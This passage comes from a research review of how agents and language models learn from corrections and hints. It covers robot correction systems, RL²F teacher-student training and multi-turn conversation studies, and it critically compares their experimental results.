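Without corrections, the agent completes about a third of a subgoal on average, roughly what it would complete by trying one room at random. With one correction, it completes more than two subgoals.

For comparison, Co-Reyes and colleagues trained an agent that received all five subgoals in a single list. It scored 0.73, which the corrected agent matched after three corrections and passed after four. The corrected agent kept improving slightly beyond the five corrections it had seen in training, reaching 0.86 after ten. Co-Reyes and colleagues suggest that corrections help because they contain only what the agent needs at that point, and that separate phrases may generalise better than one long list.

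The "absent" objects were new combinations of familiar features. For example, the agent might have seen green squares and red triangles in training, but no green triangles. It was less accurate on these objects but still beat the agents that received the whole list, which scored 0.57 and 0.62 with two different architectures.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, with access to the reward on each test task, needed more than 1,000 attempts to match the agent's performance after five corrections, though it eventually did better. Pretraining on the other tasks made it faster, but it still needed more than 1,000.

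In block pushing, the agent might be instructed to move the red block close to the magenta one without being told exactly where to put it. The script randomly chooses one of three types of correction: a direction ("Move a little left"), a relation ("Move closer to the pink block") or the correct block to push ("Touch the red block"). After five corrections, the agent scored 0.90, compared with 0.96 for an agent that received the target's exact coordinates.

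### Inferring a goal or collecting instructions

An agent that merely collected instructions and carried them out could get much the same results in the building as one that worked out what its principal wants, because each correction names the first subgoal that the agent missed.

The opening instruction names the object and the goal square, so the only hidden facts are which rooms they are in. The two rooms always differ, which leaves $6\times5=30$ possibilities, or 4.9 bits. Two corrections, such as "enter the blue room" and "enter the purple room", supply that information, and an agent that could carry out everything else would need no more. After two corrections the agent scores 0.65, so much of the help from later corrections is with steps it should be able to work out.

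Co-Reyes and colleagues also ran ablations, removing one part of the input at a time. Removing the record of past attempts lowers the final score only from 0.82 to 0.77. A correction in the strict sense depends on the behaviour it corrects, but "enter the blue room" means the same thing whatever the agent did before. Removing the instruction lowers the score to 0.79, since the corrections repeat most of its content. After one correction, the agent does almost as well without the instruction as with it, so it may be picking up whatever it finds in the named room.

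Co-Reyes and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to enter the purple room, pick up the green ball and leave. The next correction told it to go to the green goal, but on the following attempt it failed to pick up the ball. An agent that understood that its task was to deliver the ball would have had no reason to stop picking it up.

The agent does use more than the latest correction, however. When it keeps only that one, its final score falls to 0.63. It does worse after the second correction than after the first, and tends to lose progress it had already made. The full agent combines corrections from several attempts into one course of action. This is in-context adaptation, although it consists mostly of assembling a list of steps that the teacher dictates.

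Block pushing is better evidence of inference. No correction names the target, and "Move a little left" makes sense only relative to where the block ended up, so the agent has to combine the phrase with its own past behaviour. The ablations cover only the building, so they do not show how much the record of past attempts contributes here. The gain is also smaller, because following the vague instruction alone already scores 0.65. The agent can also take a phrase too literally. In one failure, it had nearly solved the task when two corrections told it to go near the green block, and it changed course so that the green block was in its way.

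Other signals helped less than named subgoals. The agent reached 0.56 after five corrections with compass directions to the next room, such as "goal room is southwest", and 0.09 with yes-or-no messages, such as "you are in the wrong room".

The limited information in a yes or no does not fully explain the score of 0.09. An agent that tried a different room each time and remembered the results would be sure to find the first room by its sixth attempt, which alone would score 0.2. This agent apparently did not learn to search by elimination, perhaps because it sees only snapshots of where it has been and imitates an expert that never searches. A stronger learner might get much more out of the same messages.

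Co-Reyes and colleagues also tested agents that received the total reward of each attempt instead of corrections. These agents did poorly in the building and reasonably well in block pushing, where the reward measures how close the block came to the target.

A hand-written grammar generated all of the language. The test sentences use the same vocabulary and sentence patterns as the training sentences, with no vague corrections like "not that one" or imprecise descriptions like calling a teal door blue. Co-Reyes and colleagues call it fake language and leave real language to future work. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to use corrections in a narrow artificial language, given tens of thousands of examples.

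### Moving advice into the weights

Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2021), in *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, wanted an agent to keep what a coach had taught it after the coach left. They divided the process into three phases:

- **Grounding.** The agent practises many simple tasks with advice in its input, and it earns reward for following the advice. A piece of advice may be the next action, a direction, a point to move to, or a subgoal such as "Open the blue door".
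- **Improvement.** A coach guides this agent through a new task. Supervised learning then trains a second policy to imitate the guided runs with no advice in its input.
- **Evaluation.** The second policy performs the new task alone.

Grounding is a form of meta-training, but the policy's input contains only the most recent piece of advice, so the agent can't combine several pieces in context to infer the goal. It has less need to, because the coach speaks during the attempt and can give the next step. Anything the agent retains beyond the latest advice is stored in its weights.

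The agent learned to follow simple advice fastest, such as which way to head at each moment. Watkins and colleagues then used this ability to teach it harder kinds of advice. A coach steered the agent with simple advice, and the researchers used supervised learning to train the network to produce the same actions from more abstract advice. This worked even for some kinds of advice that the agent could not learn to follow through reinforcement learning.

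The tests used mazes and a grid world of rooms and objects. In a 6-by-6 maze, policies trained from advice reached the goal 99% of the time when the advice was a nearby point, given as an offset from the agent's position. Policies trained to imitate an expert's demonstrations reached it 87% of the time, and policies trained on reward alone 27%. In a 13-by-13 maze, the figures were 45%, 28% and 8%. A simulated four-legged robot succeeded 80% of the time in a 3-by-3 maze but failed completely in a 7-by-10 maze with every kind of advice. With much longer training, policies trained on reward alone eventually became near-perfect in the robot's two smaller mazes, while those trained from advice levelled off.

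Across the four simple mazes, the best form of advice needed about an eighth as much supervision as demonstrations, and less than a twentieth as much as reward. Those figures include the supervision used for grounding, and count each piece of advice, each demonstrated action and each reward as one unit, although Watkins and colleagues acknowledge that these don't take a person equal effort.

Part of the study used human coaches, all of them researchers at the same university. They clicked on the screen to show agents trained by a scripted coach where to go. In the robot maze, thirty minutes of this coaching worked about as well as reward-based training with 3,000 more units of supervision. In the grid world, it gave slightly lower average success than 30 minutes of demonstrations. With two or three runs per condition, these results are only suggestive, but they show that an agent trained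 by a scripted coach can take advice from people, at least when the advice comes in the same format.

Training can fail if a door is already in front of the agent when the coach says to open one, because the agent can earn its reward by reacting to the door and ignoring the words. This is the memorisation problem that Yin and colleagues studied. The agent also learned much more easily from advice that gave a point relative to its own position than from advice that gave the same point in map coordinates, although Watkins and colleagues note that the two contain the same information.

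### Correcting a robot arm as it moves

A method that waits for a complete attempt before each correction only works if the agent can start again, and a real robot that knocks over a cup of water may not be able to. In *No, to the Right*, Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023) therefore built LILAC, a system that accepts corrections while the robot's arm is moving.

LILAC shares control between the robot and a person with a joystick. A joystick has two axes, but the arm's movements have six dimensions, so the system uses the person's instructions to set what the axes do. After the instruction "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing the joystick one way might bring the gripper towards the book. If the book reaches the shelf at the wrong angle, the person can say "tilt down a little bit", and the joystick then controls the tilt. Pressing a button to mark the correction as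 done restores the previous control scheme.

The system learned from 50 demonstrations of complete tasks and a small set of demonstrated corrections, which took under two hours to collect. Each example pairs a phrase with a movement. The network learns to compress the movement into two numbers, which become the joystick axes, and to reconstruct it from those numbers, the phrase and the scene. A language model, GPT-3, classifies phrases by whether they depend on the scene. "Towards the blue marker" does, but "tilt down" does not, so one example of "tilt down" can be used in any scene.

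LILAC keeps a stack of corrections but passes only the latest phrase to the network, after matching it to the most similar phrase in the training data. It never learns to interpret a correction in light of earlier ones, so, as Cui and colleagues point out, it can't interpret "no, the other way" or "undo that".

Twelve students used the same arm with LILAC, with a fully autonomous policy that followed the instruction, and with shared control without corrections. LILAC had the highest success rate at every stage, with significant advantages in grasping, moving the object and finishing the task. Participants also preferred it on six of seven measures. However, some of them soon controlled the arm mostly in correction mode, moving it along one axis at a time. Much of the success was therefore due to the person with the joystick, so the study is stronger evidence for the value of being able to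 intervene than for the robot's understanding of the goal. Participants disagreed about whether words such as "rotate" referred to their own point of view or the robot's.

### What a sentence can fix in current robot policies

Many recent robots use vision-language-action policies, large networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers train them on many demonstrations, each usually paired with one instruction. Such a policy accepts any sentence as input but may not respond properly to a new one. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests a basic test for robots that learn in context, which is to change only the teaching and check whether the behaviour changes appropriately.

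Current policies do badly on a simple version of this test. In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) interrupted three openly available policies partway through one task with the instruction for another. Each policy could complete over 90% of the tasks separately in the same simulated scene, but after the interruption they completed the new task only 25%, 30% and 40% of the time. For example, a robot on its way to close the oven might keep going after being told to put the bowl in the sink.

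Chen and colleagues blame the training data. If every demonstration has one fixed instruction, then once the arm is halfway to the oven, the scene alone predicts what comes next. They measure the problem with

$$I(A;L\mid S=s),$$

the information that the instruction $L$ gives about the action $A$ in situation $s$. This is Yin and colleagues' measure of memorisation with an instruction in place of feedback, and across the policies tested it correlated with success at switching tasks ($r=0.74$).

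One way to train a policy to switch instructions partway through a task is to add examples in which the same situation calls for different actions under different instructions. These examples are generated short movements that lead from the middle of one task into another. In simulation, the policy is also retrained on its own successful switches. With a real arm in a kitchen-like setting, a policy fine-tuned on ordinary demonstrations switched successfully 33% of the time. Adding the generated examples raised this to 73% but lowered success on single tasks from 90% to 85%. The policy learned to replace one instruction with another, which is a simpler skill than working out a goal from several corrections.

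Even when a policy responds to language, a sensible instruction can make it perform worse. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, left the robot policy unchanged and trained a second model to give it instructions. For each task, they tried 16 variants of a sequence of instructions and measured which raised the success rate. The second model then learned to produce the successful ones as the scene changed. In one test, a person took a green cube out of its correct basket. The robot policy alone put the cube in the wrong basket, but with the second model's updated instruction it put the cube in the right one.

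The second model also has to withhold instructions that wouldn't help. On tasks where its instructions would have lowered the success rate, it initially gave them anyway in 39% of simulated cases and 61% of cases on a real robot. Jeong and colleagues then used a separate set of test cases to raise the predicted benefit required before the model intervened, which cut the rates to 9% and 2%. The method's guarantee holds only if new situations resemble those test cases. A person correcting a robot has no such threshold and can't easily tell which wording will help.

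Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, looked at which failures a person could correct at all. They ran two policies on 90 simulated tasks outside their training set and sorted the instructions that led to failures into four types. The percentages are for the two policies:

| Type of failure | Share of failing instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood task | 47% and 50% | "The middle bowl" leads it to the bowl in the middle of the image, not of the row |
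| Wrong object | 25% and 22% | Asked for the milk, it takes a can |
| Inaccurate movement | 23% and 22% | It reaches the right object but grasps too high |
| Failed plan | 5% and 7% | It does the first step and abandons the second |

They then built a method for correcting only inaccurate movements. A person watches a failure and writes one sentence, such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model, GPT-5 mini, converts the sentence into the direction, size and time window of a push. The system adds this push to the policy's actions during that window, without giving the policy the sentence itself.

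On a real arm whose base had been moved, one language correction per run raised success at picking up and placing a familiar object from 10 out of 30 to 30 out of 30, in each of two conditions. With a new object, success rose from 2 to 24. Success at folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at zero. In simulation, corrections recovered 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. Some of those recoveries may be luck, since there was no comparison with simply trying again. In one simulated task, replaying a correction in all 50 trials fixed 5 of the 9 failures but caused 8 of the 41 successful trials to fail.

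Kwon and colleagues conclude that language corrections can fix only inaccurate movements. That limit comes from their system, which can only turn a sentence into an extra push, and a push cannot express "the other bowl". A policy that could use those words might also recover from a misunderstood task. Kwon and colleagues also note that their system learns nothing from a correction and only replays it, so every new task needs another one.

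They also asked GPT-5 mini to watch the same videos and write corrections, but its corrections recovered no failures in up to ten tries. They attribute the difference to the person's sense of how large the error was and when it happened. This is weak evidence that models can't write useful corrections, because it comes from one small model with one simple prompt. However, Kwon and colleagues cite similar errors of height and timing when the much stronger GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly.

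Other recent systems store corrections outside the robot's network. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) describes one that writes each correction into a skill file and regenerates the robot's policy. Its human study tests, among other things, whether corrections from placing a cup on a table save effort when the robot later places a box on a shelf. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses corrections to edit the list of features that the robot treats as relevant to a task. A language model can add a missing feature, broaden one that is too specific or mask one that doesn't matter. Editing this list comes closer to changing what the robot treats as the goal, but a separate language model interprets the correction.

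### Which agents learned to use corrections

Meta-training on corrections requires an outer loop that includes cases where the agent acts, receives a correction and does better by using it. Training a network that accepts language is not enough.

| System | Meta-trained to use corrections? | What happens to a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Co-Reyes and colleagues | Yes | It joins all the earlier ones in the network's input |
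| Watkins and colleagues | Partly: to follow one piece of advice at a time | It guides the next actions, and imitation moves the result into the weights |
| Cui and colleagues | No: trained on pairs of phrases and movements | It replaces the previous phrase until the person removes it |
| Chen and colleagues | No: trained to switch between instructions | It replaces the instruction |
| Jeong and colleagues | No: a second model learned what to say | It replaces the instruction |
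| Kwon and colleagues | No | It becomes a fixed adjustment that the system replays |

Only the 2018 agent learned to combine a series of corrections with its own past attempts, and it did so in small simulated worlds with scripted language. The robot policies of 2026 handle real objects and a far wider vocabulary, but they mostly treat a correction as a new command. Language Model Predictive Control, which trains a language model on whole conversations between people and robots, comes closer to combining these abilities.

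## Training language models to learn from a teacher's corrections

Language Model Predictive Control began with recorded conversations in which people taught robots. For *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024) had 35 people, none of them researchers or engineers, type messages to simulated robots. PaLM 2-S, a Google language model, answered each message with code that rewarded the robot for an outcome, such as bringing an apple close to its gripper. A motion planner then found movements that earned this reward. The person watched the robot and could correct it up to seven times before the session counted as a failure.

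The method has three steps:

1. Liang and colleagues kept 299 successful sessions as training data.
2. They trained the model to continue a session from any point to its successful end. The model therefore learned to predict the person's messages as well as its own code.
3. In a new session, the trained model writes eight possible continuations, and the system picks the one that reaches success in the fewest turns. It runs only the first piece of code from that continuation, waits for the person's actual reply and searches again.

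Model predictive control is the engineering term for this cycle of planning ahead, taking one step and planning again. The predicted messages are in effect a learned feedback model, because they reflect how people in earlier sessions reacted to the robot's actions.

The experiment covered 78 tasks on five types of robot, with 27 tasks held out of training. The table gives the results on those 27. Its last column shows what share of the sessions that didn't succeed straight away succeeded after corrections.

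| Model | Success on the first attempt | Success after corrections | Total | Rescued by corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S, untrained | 17.5% | 21.9% | 39.4% | 27% |
| Untrained, with similar past sessions in its input | 27.9% | 24.0% | 51.9% | 33% |
| Trained to predict only the final code | 41.7% | 17.8% | 59.4% | 31% |
| Trained to predict the whole session, with search | 34.8% | 31.5% | 66.3% | 48% |

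The model that learned to jump to the final code did best on the first attempt but recovered from failures only slightly better than the untrained model. The model that also learned to predict people's messages recovered much better. In successful sessions, the person's average number of messages fell from 2.4 to 1.9. Liang and colleagues call these messages corrections, although the count includes the opening instruction.

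Liang and colleagues labelled the sessions of the ten most successful users in the training data, then had the model treat every new user as one of them. Removing this label lowered success on new tasks by 10.5 percentage points on the two types of robot where they tested the change. The full method raised success by 31.5 points over the untrained model on two types of robot absent from training. A second round of training on newly collected sessions brought no further improvement.

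### A teacher with the answer sheet

Recording people is slow, and two Google DeepMind papers of February 2026 replace them with a second language model. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, call their method RL²F, for reinforcement learning with language feedback. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, named theirs after the process by which children learn how to learn from other people. The two teams overlap, and their training loops are nearly the same:

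1. A student model receives a problem in maths or programming and attempts it.
2. A program checks the answer. If the answer is correct, the conversation ends and the student earns a reward of 1.
3. If it is wrong, a teacher model reads the conversation along with information hidden from the student, such as the reference solution or the results of software tests. It writes a hint, under instructions not to reveal the answer.
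4. The student tries again with the whole conversation in its input.
5. If the student reaches the turn limit without a correct answer, it earns nothing.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusts the student's weights to make successful conversations more likely.

Steps 1 to 5 form the inner loop, and step 6 is the outer loop. The name RL²F refers to RL², where the feedback was the reward itself. The student gets a hint only after a wrong answer, so a hint also signals that the last attempt earned no reward.

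For step 6, Cook and colleagues run eight conversations about each problem. Conversation $k$ receives a reward $r_k$, and its influence on the weights depends on how that reward compares with the others:

$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}.$$

If two of the eight conversations succeed, each success has an $A_k$ of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. These values leave out a discount of 0.7 per turn, which favours early success. Training makes the student's messages in the successful conversations more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all eight fail, the student has no difference between conversations to learn from. A student that never solves a hard problem alone may solve it in two conversations out of eight with hints, which makes the problem usable for training.

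The reward depends only on the final answer, so a student that ignores the hint and guesses correctly gets the same reward as one that reaches the correct answer by following it. Training therefore encourages using hints only when they make a correct answer more likely.

### Why a copy of the student can teach

In these experiments the teacher can be a copy of the student, because the teacher is given the reference solution. Finding where an attempt departs from a correct solution is often much easier than finding the solution. A poor hint does limited harm in training, since the reward comes from the checking program and a student that follows bad advice usually fails to earn it.

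Cook and colleagues found that a stronger teacher gave more useful hints to an untrained student, but training with a stronger teacher made little difference to how well the student later used hints. The student can apparently learn this skill from a teacher no more capable than itself.

Giving the teacher the answer helps more on some tasks than on others. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) tested openly available models in the same kind of conversation, without training them. On Linguini, a set of puzzles about unfamiliar languages, giving the teacher the answer raised the share of puzzles that students solved within ten attempts from 19.5% to 46.3%. On competition maths, it raised the students' accuracy, averaged over the ten attempts, only from 0.43 to 0.48, and giving the teacher the full solution was no better than giving it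 the final answer alone.

A teacher that sees the answer might reveal it in a hint. Klissarov and colleagues checked for this with a program that searched each hint for the solution and a language model that judged whether the hint revealed it. The checks flagged 0.3% of cases on average. Cupiał and colleagues audited two of their tasks with a judge model, which found leaks in at most 5% of hints. Leaks were more common when the teacher had the answer.

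A hint can also give away most of a solution without stating the answer. In one of Cupiał and colleagues' conversations, the student has to work out how a coloured shape turns into a larger pattern. The teacher does not have the reference answer, but it lists the exact rotation for each of the pattern's four arms, so the student only has to apply this rule to draw the result. The student solves the puzzle on its next attempt.

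*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) describes a stricter test, designed for training teachers rather than students. After the lesson, the student gets a new, related problem and a record of the conversation in which the word "hidden" replaces everything the teacher wrote. Copying an answer from a hint therefore doesn't help the student solve the new problem.

### What RL²F improved

Klissarov and colleagues first used RL²F to train Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, on Olympiad-level maths. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts improved the model's first answers as much as RL²F did, but only the RL²F model's advantage grew as the conversation went on. They then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model that reasons at length before it answers, on harder maths problems. With a teacher's help, it came close to the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2, a set of graduate-level applied maths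 problems.

The improvement carried over to tasks outside maths. The table gives scores on visual puzzles (ARC-AGI), competitive programming (Codeforces) and Linguini, again with a teacher that gives hints.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | After single-attempt training | After RL²F |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

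Two of the three gains are modest, and Linguini accounts for two thirds of the average improvement of 7 points. But training on single attempts at maths problems brought almost no improvement on any of the three, so the benefit seems to come from practice with hints.

Klissarov and colleagues attribute the gains to "in-context plasticity". Plasticity is a network's ability to change its predictions in response to new information, and researchers usually study it in networks whose weights are still changing. In one conversation, the original Flash model is asked how the solution of a differential equation behaves at large distances and wrongly answers $-1/(x-t)$. The teacher objects twice, and the model repeats its answer both times, the second time without any reasoning. The RL²F model starts with the same wrong answer but reaches the correct one, $1+1/\sqrt{x-t}$, after two hints.

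This comparison is imperfect because the teacher wrote different hints in the two conversations. The mistake was to assume that the solution shrinks to zero. Both students received a hint about that, but the original model's second hint asked it only to add a small correction term, which could not have made its answer right. The scores across many problems are better evidence, and other work has found similar failures. For example, *Seq@K* (2026) documents revisions by newer models that don't fix the criticised fault.

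Klissarov and colleagues raise, but do not test, the risk that training a model to be more plastic might also make it accept wrong corrections.

### Using feedback or just trying again

A model that solves a problem on its fifth attempt may have succeeded because of the four hints it received, or because it had five tries. Cupiał and colleagues separated these explanations by letting students revise their answers without hints. They tested 13 models from four families, using each as a student and as a teacher. The table shows how much the percentage of problems solved rose between the first attempt and the tenth.

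| Task | Retries without hints | Hints from the same model | Hints from the best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | +20.7 | +24.7 | +36.9 |
| Codeforces | +17.8 | +23.8 | +35.1 |
| Linguini | +7.6 | +9.1 | +17.6 |
| ARC-AGI | +11.6 | +17.1 | +23.1 |

Retries alone produced about half of the gain that students made with their best teacher. The true share may be slightly higher, because Cupiał and colleagues chose each student's best teacher after seeing the results. Hints from the same model, which had no answer sheet in this comparison, added little on most tasks.

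Even the students without hints received some feedback, because the conversation stopped as soon as an answer was correct. Every request to revise therefore meant that the previous answer was wrong. This is the "right or wrong" signal from the eight-room example.

Differences between students explained over three quarters of the variation in how much a student-teacher pair gained, far more than differences between teachers did. The models that were best on the first attempt were not always the best at using hints. GPT-OSS-120B solved about 68% of the Codeforces problems on the first attempt and 86.5% after ten attempts with its best teacher, while Gemma 4 31B started at about 58% and reached 93%.

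This supports training students to use feedback, but it also makes the results of such training harder to interpret. Both DeepMind papers compare their students with models trained on single attempts, and neither reports a control in which the trained student retries without hints. A student trained over several turns may have learned, in part, to vary its answers after a failure, which would help in any task with a checker, whether or not the hints were useful.

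One of Cook and colleagues' measurements is less open to this objection. They calculated the probability the model assigned to the correct answer after each of the teacher's messages. In a model trained on successful ten-turn conversations, this probability rose as the hints accumulated, while the original model showed no clear trend. Extra attempts alone cannot produce this result, since the measure does not count how often the model guessed right.

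### Longer conversations

Cook and colleagues trained with at most four turns and tested with ten. The student kept solving more problems beyond the fourth turn, much as Co-Reyes and colleagues' agent kept improving beyond its fifth correction. Both agents learned to respond to feedback in a way that did not depend on the exact length of the training conversations.

They also tried training the student with supervised learning on successful conversations, which resembles Liang and colleagues' approach without the search. Reinforcement learning worked much better. The student trained with it also beat a model that had practised on single attempts with four times as many answers per problem. The two models were about equal on the first turn, but the gap widened as the conversation continued.

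The skill transferred between subjects. Students trained on maths made better use of test results when they wrote programs, and students trained on programming made better use of hints in maths. Cook and colleagues repeated the core experiments with a second open model, Qwen3-8B.

### Problems that arrive in pieces

People often begin with an incomplete request and add details later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) imitated this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by cutting complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one example, Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. He needs five hours, but a model that answers before it learns about the melting will conclude that he needs three.

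Across 15 models and six kinds of task, the models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. Their best conversations were only slightly worse, but their results varied much more from one run to the next. Laban and colleagues found that models filled gaps with assumptions, answered too early and then relied on their own wrong answers. If the model has already answered three hours, it may keep relying on that answer despite the remark about melting.

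Cook and colleagues trained their student only on complete problems, then tested it on these divided ones. Training with corrections raised its maths score from 62.7 to 69.9, while training on single attempts raised it only to 63.7. The original model scored 92.0 on the same problems in complete form, so training with corrections closed about a quarter of the gap between the two forms. Practice with corrections probably helps because divided problems also require the model to revise an answer when new information arrives.

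A better response to an incomplete problem is to ask for what is missing. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce a question if the student happens to ask one, and Cook and colleagues' student discovered this strategy slowly. They therefore added a preparatory stage called Q-priming:

1. The student attempts a problem in conversation with the teacher.
2. When its message on turn $t$ is wrong, the training program replaces it with a question with probability $0.75^t$. The probability falls from 75% on the first turn to about 32% on the fourth.
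3. To write the question, a copy of the student looks at the failed attempt and at the teacher's private information, such as the correct answer.
4. Supervised learning trains the student on the resulting conversations, and reinforcement learning follows.

After Q-priming and reinforcement learning, the student was more than five times as likely to ask a clarifying question on Laban and colleagues' problems, and it gave far fewer premature answers. When working with a teacher, it also did better at maths than a student trained in the same two stages without the added questions.

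The questions in step 3 are relevant because the model that writes them already knows the answer. In a real conversation, the student has to work out what is missing without knowing the answer. The increase in clarifying questions on divided problems suggests it can do so at least some of the time.

### Closing the gap from inside the model

A later method closes most of the gap for small models. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) noticed in *Found in Conversation* that a model does well when it sees all the pieces of a problem listed in one message, so it could serve as its own teacher without being given the answers. The teacher sees the list, and the student sees the same pieces spread over a conversation.

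Training starts with examples in which the assistant waits or asks for a specific missing detail, and answers only once it has everything. The student then holds its own conversations. For the final answer, training brings the student's predictions closer to the teacher's by minimising

$$\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{t\in Y} D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(p_t^{\text{list}}\,\|\,p_t^{\text{conversation}}\big).$$

Here $Y$ is the set of word positions in the answer, each $p_t$ gives the probabilities for the next word, and $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.

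On divided maths problems, this training closed 75% to 100% of the gap for five open models. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, which matched its 71.5% on the list. Waiting and asking were not enough, since the first stage alone brought it to only 55.6%. The second stage reached 60.0% when the replies in the middle of the conversation were prewritten, so most of its benefit depended on the student practising with its own replies. Co-Reyes and colleagues had trained their agent on its own attempts for a similar reason.

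These models trained directly on divided problems, so it is not surprising that they improved more than Cook and colleagues' models did. The result suggests that the models already had the mathematical ability and mainly failed to apply it in conversation. But the simulated users were cooperative and never changed what they wanted. In a small separate test, the users gave false numbers and later corrected them, and the trained Llama model did about as well as it had with consistent users.

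*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar problem in ten models that looked up documents to answer questions. When the questions arrived in pieces, the results of all ten varied more between runs.

### Finding the solution or finding the goal

In a maths problem, the goal of giving the correct answer is clear from the start. The teacher's hints reduce the student's uncertainty about the solution, but they carry no information about the goal. In the notation of the eight-room example, $I(g;c) = 0$, where $g$ is the goal and $c$ is a hint.

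We could call the correct answer itself the hidden goal, and the reinforcement learning algorithm would work in exactly the same way. The difference is that a student can in principle find the correct answer by thinking harder, while an agent that needs to know which of eight rooms its principal prefers can get that information only from the principal.

In a variant of RL²F, Klissarov and colleagues also trained the student to predict the teacher's hints without seeing the reference solution. At test time, the student criticised and revised its own work, and it outperformed the same kind of student paired with a teacher that had the reference solution. This self-correction can work only because the problem already contains everything needed to solve it. A student can't learn anything new about what its principal wants by generating the principal's feedback itself.

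RL²F might still teach a more general habit of paying attention to what other people say. Klissarov and colleagues tested this on ten tasks without a teacher, in which the model responded to a game, a simulated user or some other environment:

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | After single-attempt training | After RL²F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting user preferences | 29.3 | 27.4 | 32.5 |
| Movie recommendations | 69.3 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
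| Twenty Questions | 91.8 | 91.6 | 95.5 |
| Wordle | 56.7 | 57.4 | 59.0 |
| Poker | 36.8 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| Maze navigation | 75.0 | 78.4 | 87.5 |
| Sorting words into groups (Only Connect Wall) | 53.0 | 44.8 | 72.0 |
| Circuit decoding | 17.9 | 31.9 | 26.4 |
| Word chaining | 36.5 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Code editing | 21.3 | 12.2 | 18.7 |

The RL²F model beat the original on eight of the ten tasks, averaging 53.5 compared with 48.8 for the original. (The averages printed in the paper, 51.65 and 46.92, do not match its scores for the individual tasks.) Word sorting, the maze and circuit decoding account for most of the gain, and none of these three tasks depends on what a person wants.

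Scores on the two tasks about user preferences rose by 3.2 and 0.3 points. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so the 3.2-point gain is weak evidence of improvement and the 0.3-point gain is no evidence. The result on Twenty Questions is more encouraging, because the player has to identify something unknown from another party's answers, and the score rose by 3.7 of a possible 8.3 points. But the answers in that game are clear and the target is definite, whereas people's preferences are often vague and their feedback may fit several different preferences.

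Klissarov and colleagues open with a misunderstanding of this kind. After two unnamed commercial models each wrote a long explanation, the user replied "be concise". One model shortened its explanation, while the other promised to keep its replies concise but left the explanation unchanged. Both responses fit the words, and the right one depends on why the user wrote them. The example shows why interpreting corrections well matters, but it includes no comparison of a model before and after RL²F, so it is not evidence that training on maths fixes the problem.

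Liang and colleagues' older experiment is in some ways a better test of whether a model can learn what people want. The researchers assigned the tasks, but people chose their own words and decided whether the robot had succeeded. An instruction like "move a bit to the left" may mean different distances to different users, and the model could do well only if it satisfied the particular user giving the instruction.

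Real conversations with chatbots contain similar evidence. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for YES or NO, receives a full sentence and complains. The method uses such complaints to train the model's weights. It compares how likely the model considers each word $w$ of the original reply with and without the user's follow-up $f$ in its input:

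$$\log\frac{P_\theta(w\mid h,f)}{P_\theta(w\mid h)}.$$

Here $h$ is the conversation up to that word. The value is negative for words the model would have been less likely to write if it had known about the complaint, such as the rest of the unwanted sentence. Training makes those words less likely. The method uses the model's existing ability to interpret a complaint in context and trains that interpretation into its weights, so it can be no better than the interpretation.

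*PB-GRPO* (2026) comes closest to the hidden-goal objective. It trains an assistant in conversations with simulated users, played by language models, who have different personas and preferences that they do not state outright. After each conversation, a scoring system rates from 0 to 1 how well the assistant satisfied those preferences. The method normalises each score against the scores for users with similar preferences, because mixing very different users can make training unstable. The preferences vary and the assistant has to infer them, as the argument against proxy goals requires. But no program can check satisfaction as reliably as a maths answer, and an assistant trained this way learns to get high scores, whether or not real users would agree with them.

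## Scores and praise as feedback

PB-GRPO uses its scores in the outer loop, to adjust the assistant's weights. A person can also give a score during the episode, and the agent has to use it to work out what to do next. As in RL², the score is recorded in the history next to the action that earned it. A single score is of little use, so the agent has to try another action and see whether the score goes up.

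### What it costs to learn from a number

Suppose the principal wants a block at a particular point on a table and scores each attempt by the remaining distance. The first attempt ends 10 centimetres away, so the point lies on a circle of that radius around the block. A second attempt gives another circle, which normally crosses the first in two places. The agent tries one of them and is right half the time, so it needs three or four attempts in all. If the principal had said "six centimetres left and eight centimetres back" after the first attempt, the second would have succeeded. With $n$ quantities to set instead of two, the agent needs $n+1.5$ attempts on average if it gets exact scores, but still only two if it gets a full correction.

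People's scores are noisy. If someone's ratings of the same attempt have a standard deviation of one point, and one attempt is truly one point better than another, the agent needs about six ratings of each to pick the better one 95% of the time.

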